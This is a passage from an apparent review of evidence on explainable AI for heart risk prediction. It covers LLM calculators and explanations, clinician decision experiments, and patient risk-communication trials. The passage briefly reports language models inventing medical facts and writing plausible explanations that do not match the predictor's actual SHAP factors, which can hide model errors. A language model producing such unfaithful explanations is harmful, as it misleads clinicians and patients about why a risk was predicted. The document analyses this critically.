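Much of the difficulty of doing the whole calculation in one step comes from recalling the formula. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found that including the formula with the question raised a mid-range model's score from 52% to 82%. GPT-5.2, with access to search and other tools, solved most of the questions that this model still got wrong, which suggests that GPT-5.2 could score about 95% overall with those tools. The paper also reports more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, including one in the Framingham code. Because software applies the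 same calculation every time, a programmer's mistake is repeated for every patient.

Language models don't always use the tools they have well. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) tested models on 118 less tidy tasks, with vague requests and patient data that the model had to find in a medical records database. Claude Opus 4.5 calculated only 34% of the answers correctly. The models made up medical facts, made arithmetic errors and sometimes avoided the tools. Newer models may do better, but the Explainability Assistant's design prevents one of these failures, because the language model can't obtain a result to report and the user gets the number from the software.

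Explanations are harder to check than calculations, because a freely written explanation can make medical sense without describing how the risk model reached its prediction. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, gave a language model the data of intensive care patients and their predicted risk of death, but not the SHAP contributions. They scored the overlap between the reasons it wrote and the top three SHAP factors from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same factors). The average score was 0.17, and half of the explanations included none of the top three SHAP factors.

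They then split the work into steps, one of which applied medical guidelines. The explanations referred to guidelines far more often, but the overlap with SHAP fell to 0.08. The language model was explaining why such a patient might die, which a doctor may find more convincing than the predictor's actual reasons. If the predictor has made a mistake, a convincing medical explanation could hide it. The study used only 14 cases and a very small language model, but a better one would face the same problem, because it couldn't tell from the patient's data how the predictor used them.

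An intermediate approach is to calculate the SHAP contributions first and then have a language model put them into words. In *NEURON* (2026), texts written this way mentioned factors that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP contributions. They scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP output alone. But a text can mention the right factor and still misstate its effect. To catch such errors, *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) has a language model extract each factor's rank, direction and value from the text. Software compares these with the SHAP table, and the model that wrote the text corrects any mismatches before the user reads it.

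Explanations written by language models can also differ between groups of people. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs and education. The predictors did not use sex, race or other protected characteristics. When the researchers disclosed these to the language models, some groups got less explanation or a more negative one. Withholding the characteristics mostly solved this. The developers of a heart risk tool can't withhold age and sex, because the prediction uses them. They would have to compare the explanations that men and women, and younger and older patients, receive.

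## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

A doctor can like an explanation and still make the same decision as before, or a worse one. Studies of explained predictions measure four different outcomes:

- liking: clinicians say that the explanation is clear or useful
- trust: they say that they would rely on the model
- following: their decision moves towards the model's advice
- deciding correctly: their decision is right more often

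Patients benefit mainly from the last of these. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to know the right answer.

### Liking and trust

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German health professionals involved in heart failure care: 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. The prototype uses seven blood values to estimate the chance that a patient's heart failure is about to worsen suddenly. Each participant saw the same prediction explained in three ways: by a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals and an anchor. Twelve ranked SHAP first, two the anchor and one the counterfactuals.

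Participants liked the bars because they could take them in quickly, but seven were unsure what some of the values or labels meant, even though the interviewers had briefly introduced each method. "I don't know what a SHAP value is," one cardiologist said. Six people misread the counterfactuals as one patient's results over time. Another cardiologist worried that a counterfactual with a higher haemoglobin level might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

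Ten of the 15 clinicians said that the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical reasoning. For example, one had expected NT-proBNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, to matter most, and it did. The interviews can't show whether these clinicians would have noticed an implausible chart, because they saw only an example that two experienced cardiologists had already checked for plausibility.

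Many evaluations stop at this stage or earlier. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations at all and only 11% used feedback from health professionals. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on heart rhythm increased their trust in the prediction, but they made no decisions with the reports. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, however, adding explanations did not significantly change professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

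A small Italian study shows why clinicians' ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians each reviewed predictions of whether ten COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. They liked SHAP explanations best, mainly for their simplicity. They knew that some predictions were wrong, but not that half were. On average they agreed with 86% of the predictions, so even if they accepted every correct one, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

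This looks like over-reliance, or following a model when it is wrong. But Bergomi and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the hospital may sometimes have made the worse choice. The clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which could have made them more confident in the model. Nobody reviewed predictions without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations caused any over-reliance.

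### How far advice moves a decision

Researchers can measure following by asking for an estimate before and after the advice. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates the invented heart patient's ten-year risk at 20%, sees the formula's 32%, and revises the estimate to 26%. The doctor has moved 6 of the 12 percentage points toward the formula's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor ignored the formula and 1 if the doctor adopted its figure. If the doctor's first estimate had also been 32%, the measure would be undefined because the two figures would not differ.

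A higher weight of advice doesn't necessarily make the doctor's estimate more accurate. The doctor's revision here has a weight of 0.5 whether or not the formula is well calibrated for this patient. If it is, the revision reduces the error from 12 percentage points to 6. In the healthier population described earlier, where such patients have an actual risk of 19%, the same revision increases the error from 1 point to 7.

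*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) used this measure in a simulated triage exercise. Thirty-two physicians in Vienna had four hours to assess the records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and then gave a second one of their own. They believed that two AI systems were advising them, one of which came with explanations. In fact the survival figures were the same for both, and the explanation was a chart of supposedly influential factors. Some of the factors were fictional, and their values were randomly generated.

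The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least seven months after the sessions, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Not everyone remembered, but the median answer was 4 out of 10 for the system without explanations and 7 for the one with them. The meaningless chart seems to have made physicians trust the system more without making them give its advice more weight, although some had questioned items on the chart.

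The physicians kept their original rating in 30% of assessments, and in the rest they typically moved it about halfway toward the tool's prediction. The median shift was only 4 percentage points, but shifts of that size can matter near a threshold. By the study's estimates, a patient rated at about 51% had an even chance of getting an intensive care bed, and adding 4 points to that rating would raise the chance to about 64%.

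Intensive care doctors also seem to respond more to the advice than to the explanation when prescribing drugs. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and a blood pressure drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had given, an AI recommendation, or the same recommendation with the five most important features.

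| What the doctors saw | Average shift in fluid dose, compared with no advice |
|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour (not statistically significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml per hour |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 ml per hour |

The explanation did not shift the doses of either drug any further. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful were no more likely to choose doses close to the explained advice, so asking people whether an explanation influenced them is a poor way to measure its influence. The study couldn't show whether the AI improved the prescriptions, because experts don't agree on the right doses for these patients.

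The explanation was also rather weak. The AI assigns each patient to one of 750 groups and recommends a dose for the group. The five features showed why the patient was in that group, but a doctor choosing a dose would also want to know why the dose suits the group. Some participants said the features made little physiological sense.

### When more following leads to better decisions

What clinicians need is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An explanation can raise accuracy without improving this ability. Suppose a doctor has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat, and follows 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. An explanation makes the doctor follow both kinds more often, 80% and 60% of the time. The doctor is no better at telling them apart, but the number of correct decisions can change:

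| Times the model is right, out of 100 | Correct decisions without the explanation | Correct decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 66 | 72 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 58 | 56 |

If the model is usually right in an experiment, any explanation that persuades people to follow its advice can look helpful. To find out whether an explanation helps people catch the model's errors, researchers have to include wrong advice and report the results for those cases separately.

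An experiment outside medicine found roughly this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made their decisions more accurate by making them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Mishra and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis with similar results. AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the prediction didn't improve it further.

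### A sound model and a biased one

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the largest clinical experiment described here, tested both good and bad advice. It was a vignette study, so participants assessed written cases instead of treating real patients. It recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The cases gave the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause.

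Each participant first assessed two cases without AI. They then saw three predictions from a sound model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the participants also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

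| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

On these figures, one biased prediction cancels the benefit of about four sound ones when clinicians see no heatmaps, or about two when they do.

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant (95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). Heatmaps could still help somewhat, but they are very unlikely to have undone the whole loss. Regulators had encouraged developers to provide explanations partly so that clinicians could catch a model's mistakes, and this study gives regulators little reason to rely on explanations for that.

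A heatmap is also harder to interpret than a list of named factors. If a risk score had the same bias, its SHAP chart would show a large bar labelled "age". A clinician could easily read that bar but might see nothing wrong with it, because age does raise the risk of pneumonia and heart disease.

### Who gains from explanations

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from doctors working outside their specialty. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses to 222 physicians, who were radiologists or specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Some X-rays had a mark showing where the suggested problem was. The marks improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists' own gain of 3.4%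 was not statistically significant.

A mark of this kind lets a physician who overlooked a small shadow check the marked spot for it. But all the advice in the experiment was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the physicians would have rejected a mark in the wrong place.

The same limitation affects a study of sore throats. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, asked 121 US clinicians who see patients by video or phone to diagnose eight patients from a photograph and a list of symptoms. For the first four, they had the Centor score, an established points score for strep throat. For the other four, they had the prediction of a mock AI system, supported by its accuracy figures, the contributions of four visible signs, or photographs of similar cases. The AI was always right:

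| Support | Correct diagnoses | Patients without strep referred for a test | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 42% | 30% | 4.95 |
| AI with accuracy figures | 69% | 45% | 4.65 |
| AI with contributions | 63% | 51% | 4.62 |
| AI with similar cases | 76% | 40% | 4.82 |

The clinicians agreed with the AI more often than with the familiar score, but said they trusted it slightly less, and they ordered more tests for people who didn't need them. Ordering a test seems reasonable for a clinician who has never used the AI and doesn't know that it is always right, but the extra tests would remove some of the benefit of a remote diagnosis.

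This experiment provides little evidence on whether explanations help, because nobody saw the AI's prediction without one. The comparison with the Centor score was also uneven, because the AI display showed "positive" or "negative", while the score gave the patients who had strep a probability of only 11–17%. A clinician who concluded "probably not strep" from that number interpreted it correctly, but the study counted the answer as an error. The comparison among the three kinds of explanation is fairer. Showing similar cases led to significantly more correct diagnoses than showing contributions, so the format that the heart specialists preferred may not be the most useful for every task.

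Less experienced clinicians also gained most in a study of insulin doses. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose doses for 40 hospital patients three times: on their own, with an AI's recommended dose, and with the dose plus an explanation. Their average error, measured against the choices of three specialists, was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The improvement from no AI to explained AI was statistically significant, but the improvement from adding the explanation to the recommended dose was not.

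Every clinician went through the three conditions in the same order, with the same patients, at least a week apart, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Confidence also rose, from 7.2 to 7.8 and then 8.5 out of 10. The more experienced group became more confident although their accuracy barely changed, which could be a problem if it makes them less likely to ask for a second opinion.

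He and colleagues then ran a small test on ten cases. They kept the AI's recommended doses but secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling which factor went with which contribution. The AI's benefit, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a loss. Junior clinicians were affected most.

Unlike the random chart in the triage exercise, these faulty explanations clearly influenced people. It is hard to say whether people were wrong to react as they did, because a doctor who sees a nonsensical reason for a recommendation has good grounds to doubt it and could not know that the recommendation itself was fine. The lesson for developers is that a bad explanation can lead doctors not to follow good advice.

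Inexperienced clinicians have more to gain from good advice, but less knowledge to help them reject bad advice. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* reports that health professionals feared novices would follow recommendations automatically. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was unsure. Experts may have been better able to judge whether the reasons applied to the patient.

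### Why explanations seldom expose errors

To catch an error using an explanation, a clinician has to look at the explanation, understand what it shows about the model, recognise that the model should not work that way, and act on that knowledge.

Clinicians may not pay more attention to explanations when a tool's advice is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. A screen showed a recommended dose, which was sometimes unsafe, and four kinds of explanation. The physicians' eyes settled on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, and nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice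 and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few physicians, though, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

The result makes sense if doctors judge a recommendation mainly by comparing it with what they would have done. An intensive care doctor can often see that a dose is dangerous without knowing how the computer arrived at it. A risk prediction is harder to judge this way, because few doctors would have a strong sense of whether a patient's ten-year risk is 19% or 32%.

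Clinicians who do look at an explanation may not understand it. According to Malcom and Smith, when the biased model in the vignette study overestimated the risk of pneumonia in older patients, the heatmap could highlight areas of low bone density. To recognise the problem, a clinician would have to work out that the model was treating low bone density as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, told them that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

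Sometimes the explanation contains no sign of the error. In the healthier population where the invented patient's actual risk is 19%, the formula's only mistake is its starting value, which should be about −3.2 instead of −2.5. The weights are all correct, so each factor's contribution on the log-odds scale is the same whether the starting value is right or wrong. A cardiologist could agree with every bar in the explanation, and the predicted risk would still be far too high. Only a comparison with the outcomes of similar local patients would reveal the error.

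Developers can also hide a model's errors by adjusting its explanations to match what clinicians expect. The insulin researchers had medical experts review their explanations, then added constraints to keep the explanations from contradicting medical knowledge. For example, rising blood sugar could no longer appear as a reason to lower the dose. The overlap between the explanations' top ten factors and those chosen by experts rose from 59% to 81%, but the model that recommended the dose was unchanged. If the model did lower the dose when blood sugar rose, doctors would need to know, and the original explanation would have been more likely to show it.

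An explanation is more useful when clinicians can check it against something they know or can see. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim than on whether they get an explanation. Clinicians can check a mark on an X-ray by looking at the image, but they mostly can't check a SHAP contribution, because examining a patient won't show that smoking accounts for 9.8 points of risk.

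The contributions can still draw attention to a wrong input. If the invented patient has never smoked but the record wrongly lists a history of smoking, the predicted risk is 32% when it should be 19%. Smoking has the largest bar on the chart, so the patient, or a doctor who knows the patient, would probably notice the error if they saw it. The experiments above mostly tested faulty models and faulty advice, so they may underestimate how much explanations help people find mistakes in a patient's record.

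Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by requiring them to commit to their own answer first. According to Mishra and colleagues, adding effort in this way reduces over-reliance. But Jackson and colleagues report one medical experiment in which clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

### The evidence across studies

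Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of AI-assisted medical decisions, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that explanations made performance worse.

This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones, and some of the six may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. It also combines experiments in which the AI was nearly always right with others in which it was often wrong. Explanations made wrong advice more damaging in three of the studies and made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice in two. One study found both effects, as expected if its explanations simply made the AI more persuasive. But persuasion can't explain all the results, because two other studies found that explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust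 in it.

The results may not apply well to heart risk scores. Of the 45 studies, 36 were about diagnosis, 29 used images or video, and only three concerned triage or risk assessment. With images, a clinician can also compare a highlighted area with the picture underneath, which isn't possible with a risk score. Even with images, the gain from explanations is often small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The prediction made a clear difference, but the extra 0.8 points from the explanation was not statistically significant.

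A clinician can also understand a patient's risk better without treating the patient differently. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that predicted risks of death made clinicians' own prognoses more accurate. Stating the risk itself helped more than giving only a comparison. But the predictions did not change key decisions about referring patients to palliative care or planning their future care with them. The study didn't test explanations, so it can't show whether they would have changed those decisions.

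Only two of the 45 studies took place in real care. In their introduction, Jackson and colleagues also cite two hospital deployments: a 2023 trial of a model for preventing blood clots in children, and a 2025 study of AI support for emergency triage. They report that clinicians in these deployments rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own first judgement, so patients' outcomes did not change. In many experiments, by contrast, participants relied too much on the advice. Clinicians responsible for a real patient may be more cautious than survey participants. If so, they would need good reasons to accept correct advice as well as to reject wrong advice.

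Experience with a tool could also change the results. People usually adjust their trust as they see how often a system is right, but they have little chance to do so in an hour-long vignette study. Only one study in the review followed clinicians over time, and their adherence to treatment guidelines rose steadily during two weeks with the AI. Clinicians received no feedback on how well they had done with the AI's help in any of the 45 studies, although such feedback might be better than an explanation at teaching them when to rely on it.

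## Whether risk information leads patients to act

Telling a patient about a 32% risk can prevent a heart attack only if the patient takes in the number, decides to act on it, stops smoking or starts a tablet, and keeps going long enough for their blood pressure or cholesterol to fall.

In randomised trials, telling people their cardiovascular risk clearly improved their understanding of it and slightly lowered their blood pressure and cholesterol, but the pooled results showed no drop in heart attacks and strokes. Nearly all of these trials tested ways of communicating a risk rather than explanations of how a model calculated it.

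### From understanding to action

*Cardiovascular disease risk communication and prevention* (Bakhit, Fien and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest summary, covering 62 randomised trials. In a pooled analysis of ten of these trials, people who received risk information had 2.31 times the odds of judging their own risk correctly (95% interval 1.63 to 3.27). If 40% of people would judge it correctly without the information, about 61% would do so with it.

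People who understand their risk better don't always intend to do more about it. The table gives odds ratios for intending to make a change, measured straight after the information, and for making the change within a year. A value of 1 means no effect:

| Change | Intending to make it | Making it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 1.65 (0.96–2.85) | 1.00 (0.65–1.54) |
| More physical activity | 1.02 (0.86–1.21) | 1.05 (0.91–1.21) |
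| Better diet | 0.71 (0.38–1.34) | 1.50 (1.21–1.86) |
| Starting or keeping to preventive drugs | 1.21 (1.09–1.34) | 1.45 (1.00–2.11) |

In the table, both intentions and actions improved only for drugs. The odds ratio for acting, compared with usual care, was even higher among people without existing heart disease, at 1.82. Bakhit and colleagues suggest that people would rather take a tablet than try something harder, such as exercising or quitting smoking.

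Oddly, people who received risk information were no more likely to plan a better diet but were more likely to report eating one. This may be entirely because different trials measured the two outcomes. But people also reported their own eating habits, usually knowing which group they were in, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

The smoking result is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. If 10% of smokers quit with usual care, the interval for those given risk information runs from about 7% to 15%. Still, smokers already know that smoking is harmful, so a percentage may add little. *Communicating cardiovascular risk*, a review of 37 qualitative studies, reports that many patients see limited practical value in risk scores and form their own informal estimates from other sources.

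### Blood pressure, cholesterol and heart attacks

Blood tests and blood pressure readings are more reliable than people's reports of their own habits. Bakhit and colleagues found that risk information lowered systolic pressure by an average of 1.67 mmHg more than the comparison across 23 trials, and total cholesterol by 0.10 mmol/L more across 20 trials. Blood glucose didn't change.

An earlier review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found similar results. *Risk scoring for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Karmali, Persell and colleagues, 2017) covered 41 trials with 194,035 people who had no cardiovascular disease. Providing a risk score lowered systolic pressure by 2.77 units and cholesterol by 0.10 mmol/L, typically after a year. In the invented formula, changes of that size would lower the patient's risk from 32.1% to 30.4%.

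Some of this improvement probably comes from doctors prescribing more drugs rather than from patients changing their habits. Among higher-risk people in the Cochrane review, 15.7% of those in the risk score groups got new or stronger cholesterol drugs, compared with 10.7% of those who got usual care. The figures for blood pressure drugs were 17.2% and 11.4%. Bakhit and colleagues found no clear effect on prescribing overall, perhaps because they didn't limit that analysis to higher-risk people, whose scores give doctors a reason to prescribe.

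Only three trials in the Cochrane review provided usable counts of cardiovascular events. They followed 99,070 people for between one and ten years. Events occurred in 5.4% of people in the risk score groups and 5.3% of people in the other groups, a relative risk of 1.01 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.08).

Such small falls in blood pressure could not have prevented many events, and the trial results make even the expected small reduction unlikely. Sperrin and colleagues estimate that each additional unit of systolic pressure multiplies the hazard by 1.025, so a lasting fall of 2.77 units should cut events by about 7%, from 53 per 1,000 people to 49 or 50. The trials' estimate was 54, with an interval of 51 to 58.

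The falls may not have lasted, or the three large trials may not have achieved them. Karmali and colleagues also rated this evidence as low quality, because all three trials had a high risk of bias and, by their own reports, too little statistical power to detect a difference in events. Their search ended in March 2016, so the estimate excludes later studies.

### Heart age instead of a percentage

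People remember a heart age better than a percentage, but there is little evidence that they act on it more. In four of the five online experiments that Bonner and colleagues reviewed, people's intentions to change their lifestyle did not differ between the two formats. In the fifth, a Dutch experiment that showed people hypothetical results, those who saw a heart age were more inclined to visit their doctor and to exercise, but no more inclined to eat better or take medication.

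One Spanish trial in the review gave some employees a percentage, others a heart age, and a third group neither. It followed 2,844 people for a year:

| Average change after a year | Usual care | Percentage | Heart age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | +1.0 | −2.3 | −4.4 |
| Total cholesterol (mg/dL) | +5.4 | −3.4 | −6.5 |
| Weight (kg) | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Exercise sessions per week | −0.35 | +0.68 | +0.88 |

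The heart age group had the best results in every row. However, people in that group used an interactive website, while those in the percentage group only heard their figure from a member of staff, so the website may explain some of the difference. The researchers also didn't report a statistical comparison between these two groups.

A Norwegian trial isolated the effect of heart age better. Pharmacies gave 257 people lifestyle advice and colour-coded results for each risk factor, and also told about half of them their heart age. The staff liked heart age, but it had made no difference to exercise, blood pressure or cholesterol after four weeks, which is a short time for any of these to change.

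### Pictures of a patient's own arteries

Images may have more effect than either kind of number. Bakhit and colleagues cite a 2022 review of nine kinds of tool, which found that tools using cardiovascular imaging had the biggest effect on both intentions and behaviour.

VIPVIZA, a Swedish trial, tested this in 3,532 people aged 40, 50 or 60. All of them had a health check with lifestyle advice and an ultrasound scan of the carotid arteries in the neck, but only half received their scan results. *Improved adherence to statin treatment and differences in results* describes the results they got by post, which showed a red circle if the scan had found plaque, the fatty deposits that narrow arteries, and a green circle if it had not. A coloured gauge compared the age of their arteries with their real age. The accompanying letter explained that lifestyle changes and drugs can affect how the disease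 progresses. A nurse phoned them two to four weeks later, and their doctors also received the results.

After a year, the two groups' average risk differed by 1.07 on the Framingham score and 0.16 on SCORE, a European risk score, according to Physician's Weekly. Framingham risk had fallen among people who saw their pictures and risen among those who didn't. Bonner and colleagues report that the picture group also used more cholesterol-lowering drugs and that their cholesterol fell more, but that the differences in blood pressure and weight were not statistically significant.

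*Evaluation after delayed and repeated intervention in the VIPVIZA-extended randomized controlled trial* (Norberg, Wennberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit was still present after three years. The researchers then gave the control group their pictures too, so later results can't show how people would have fared if they had never seen one. A ten-year follow-up is under way, according to *AI-Assisted Carotid Ultrasound for Nonexpert Use in Primary Care Cardiovascular Prevention*.

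VIPVIZA is good evidence that the whole intervention lowers calculated risk for at least three years. It can't show how much the picture contributed, because the control group also didn't get the letter or the phone call, and their doctors didn't get the scan results. More prescribing by the doctors who did get the results could explain part of the effect.

The scan also gave people new information about their bodies, whereas a SHAP chart only shows how the model used facts already in the patient's record. VIPVIZA's success is therefore weak evidence that a SHAP chart would have a similar benefit.

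### Advice, reminders and support

Many trials of "risk communication" gave people much more than risk information. In 22 of the 62 trials in Bakhit and colleagues' review, the intervention had several parts, which could include counselling, exercise sessions, referrals, prescriptions and follow-up appointments. The reviewers had planned to analyse these components but had too little data. *Cardiovascular disease risk communication alone is not enough* (Griffiths, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) criticised the review as potentially misleading.

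Trials of digital tools have the same problem. In *The effectiveness of eHealth-based cardiovascular disease risk communication*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026) combined 23 trials of apps, websites, phone calls and similar tools, with 11,311 participants. Systolic blood pressure fell by 0.16 standard deviations, probably 2 or 3 mmHg. Unlike Bakhit and colleagues, they found that people exercised more and were more likely to stop smoking. They found no significant effect on diet, medication adherence or overall risk scores.

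Jin and colleagues suggest that the reviews disagree partly because the older one included interventions that did more than communicate risk. But 21 of their own 23 interventions added personalised suggestions to the risk estimate, and 13 of those also tracked people's progress or sent reminders. It seems at least as likely that the suggestions and reminders produced the effects in their review. They cite earlier evidence that text messages and apps help people to stop smoking.

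In a Hungarian study, *From Misperception to Prevention*, all 200 participants received their risk in writing, and some also had individual or group sessions. A year later, the share who judged their risk accurately had risen from 39.0% to 50.5%, but neither accuracy nor health differed significantly between the forms of communication. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the sessions.

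Support can only help if patients can do something effective about their risk. *From bedside to bench* compares the heart risk tool QRISK3 with models that predict psychosis. A high QRISK3 score leads to preventive treatments that work, whereas even an accurate prediction of psychosis may do little to prevent it because there are few effective preventive treatments. The modest results of heart risk tools therefore probably have more to do with getting people to start and continue treatments than with a lack of effective ones.

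### How little of this evidence concerns explanations

None of the trials described here gave all participants the same kind of risk estimate and randomly assigned only some of them to see how the model had reached it. Jin and colleagues sorted the digital interventions into four components (assessing the risk, presenting it, making suggestions, and tracking or reminding), none of which was explaining the model's output. In the heart risk chatbot study described earlier, lay people played patients, so the study could not measure whether they changed their own habits.

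The closest evidence comes from two Canadian trials in the heart age review. In the first, doctors gave patients a printed profile showing their eight-year risk of coronary disease, their cardiovascular age, and how far the risk would drop if they changed one or more risk factors. The last item is much like a what-if query. Among 958 patients, cholesterol fell more after three months in those given a profile than in those given usual care, but their blood pressure fell no more.

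In the second trial, 3,053 patients received either usual care or a profile followed by regular updates on their risk. After a year, LDL (harmful) cholesterol had fallen by 51.2 mg/dL in the profile group and 48.0 mg/dL in the usual-care group. About 94% of the improvement would therefore have happened without the profile. Neither trial can show the effect of the what-if information alone, because the control groups got no profile.

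Recordings of 173 British consultations suggest that what-if queries may prompt patients to ask questions. Doctors used one of two risk calculators, JBS-3 or QRISK. With JBS-3, they showed the effect of changing a risk factor in 92% of consultations, and 32% of patients asked questions about their risk. With QRISK, they showed this effect in 22% of consultations, and 12% of patients asked questions. But doctors using JBS-3 also discussed heart age more often, which could explain some of the difference, and the study didn't track what patients did afterwards.

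A trial would have to be large to settle whether explanations help. If systolic pressure has a standard deviation of 15 units, researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.67 units, the average effect of the risk communication that Bakhit and colleagues reviewed. They would need about 5,000 per group if adding an explanation to the risk number had half that effect. Most of the studies of explanation tools described earlier had a few dozen participants.

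### Doctors who use AI

Patients' willingness to act may also depend on the kind of tool their doctor uses. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 American adults. Each considered six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy or to go home from the emergency room with heart failure. In each case the recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator or a doctor with AI, in a randomly assigned pattern. The odds ratios compare each source with the doctor who used a risk calculator:

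| Source of the recommendation | Likely to follow it | Trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.88 (0.75–1.04) | 1.35 (1.13–1.61) |
| Doctor with AI | 0.84 (0.72–0.99) | 0.59 (0.50–0.69) |

The doctor's use of AI had little effect on whether respondents intended to follow the recommendation. The survey's baseline respondent was an older white man with average numeracy, deciding on sepsis treatment for a relative. Excluding undecided answers, his estimated chance of intending to follow the recommendation was 89% if the doctor used a risk calculator and 87% if the doctor used AI. His chance of trusting it fell more, from 86% to 79%. Intentions were also nearly the same for a doctor with AI as for a doctor alone.

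The survey can't show why people had less trust in the doctor who used AI. Beforehand, the researchers told everyone that risk calculators can easily explain their predictions because they use simple maths, and that AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". Respondents may have reacted to that difference, to the word "AI" or to opinions they already held. The difference also doesn't hold for every tool. SCORE2 is a risk calculator, but few people could follow its formula, and the machine-learning model behind the Explainability Assistant is a small decision tree.

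Respondents rarely mentioned explanations when asked about their concerns. The researchers gave each comment a single main theme, and only 21 of 1,172 comments about AI (1.8%) were mainly about transparency. About 9% concerned errors and another 9% trust in general. An explanation of the prediction would probably not change the mind of the respondent who wrote, "I'll never have faith in a machine!"

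Rossi and colleagues collected the answers in June and July 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed a lot since then. None of the six decisions was about preventing a heart attack. The respondents also said only what they would do in an imagined situation, and the trials of risk communication show that intentions can be only loosely related to actions.

### Anxiety, false reassurance and numeracy

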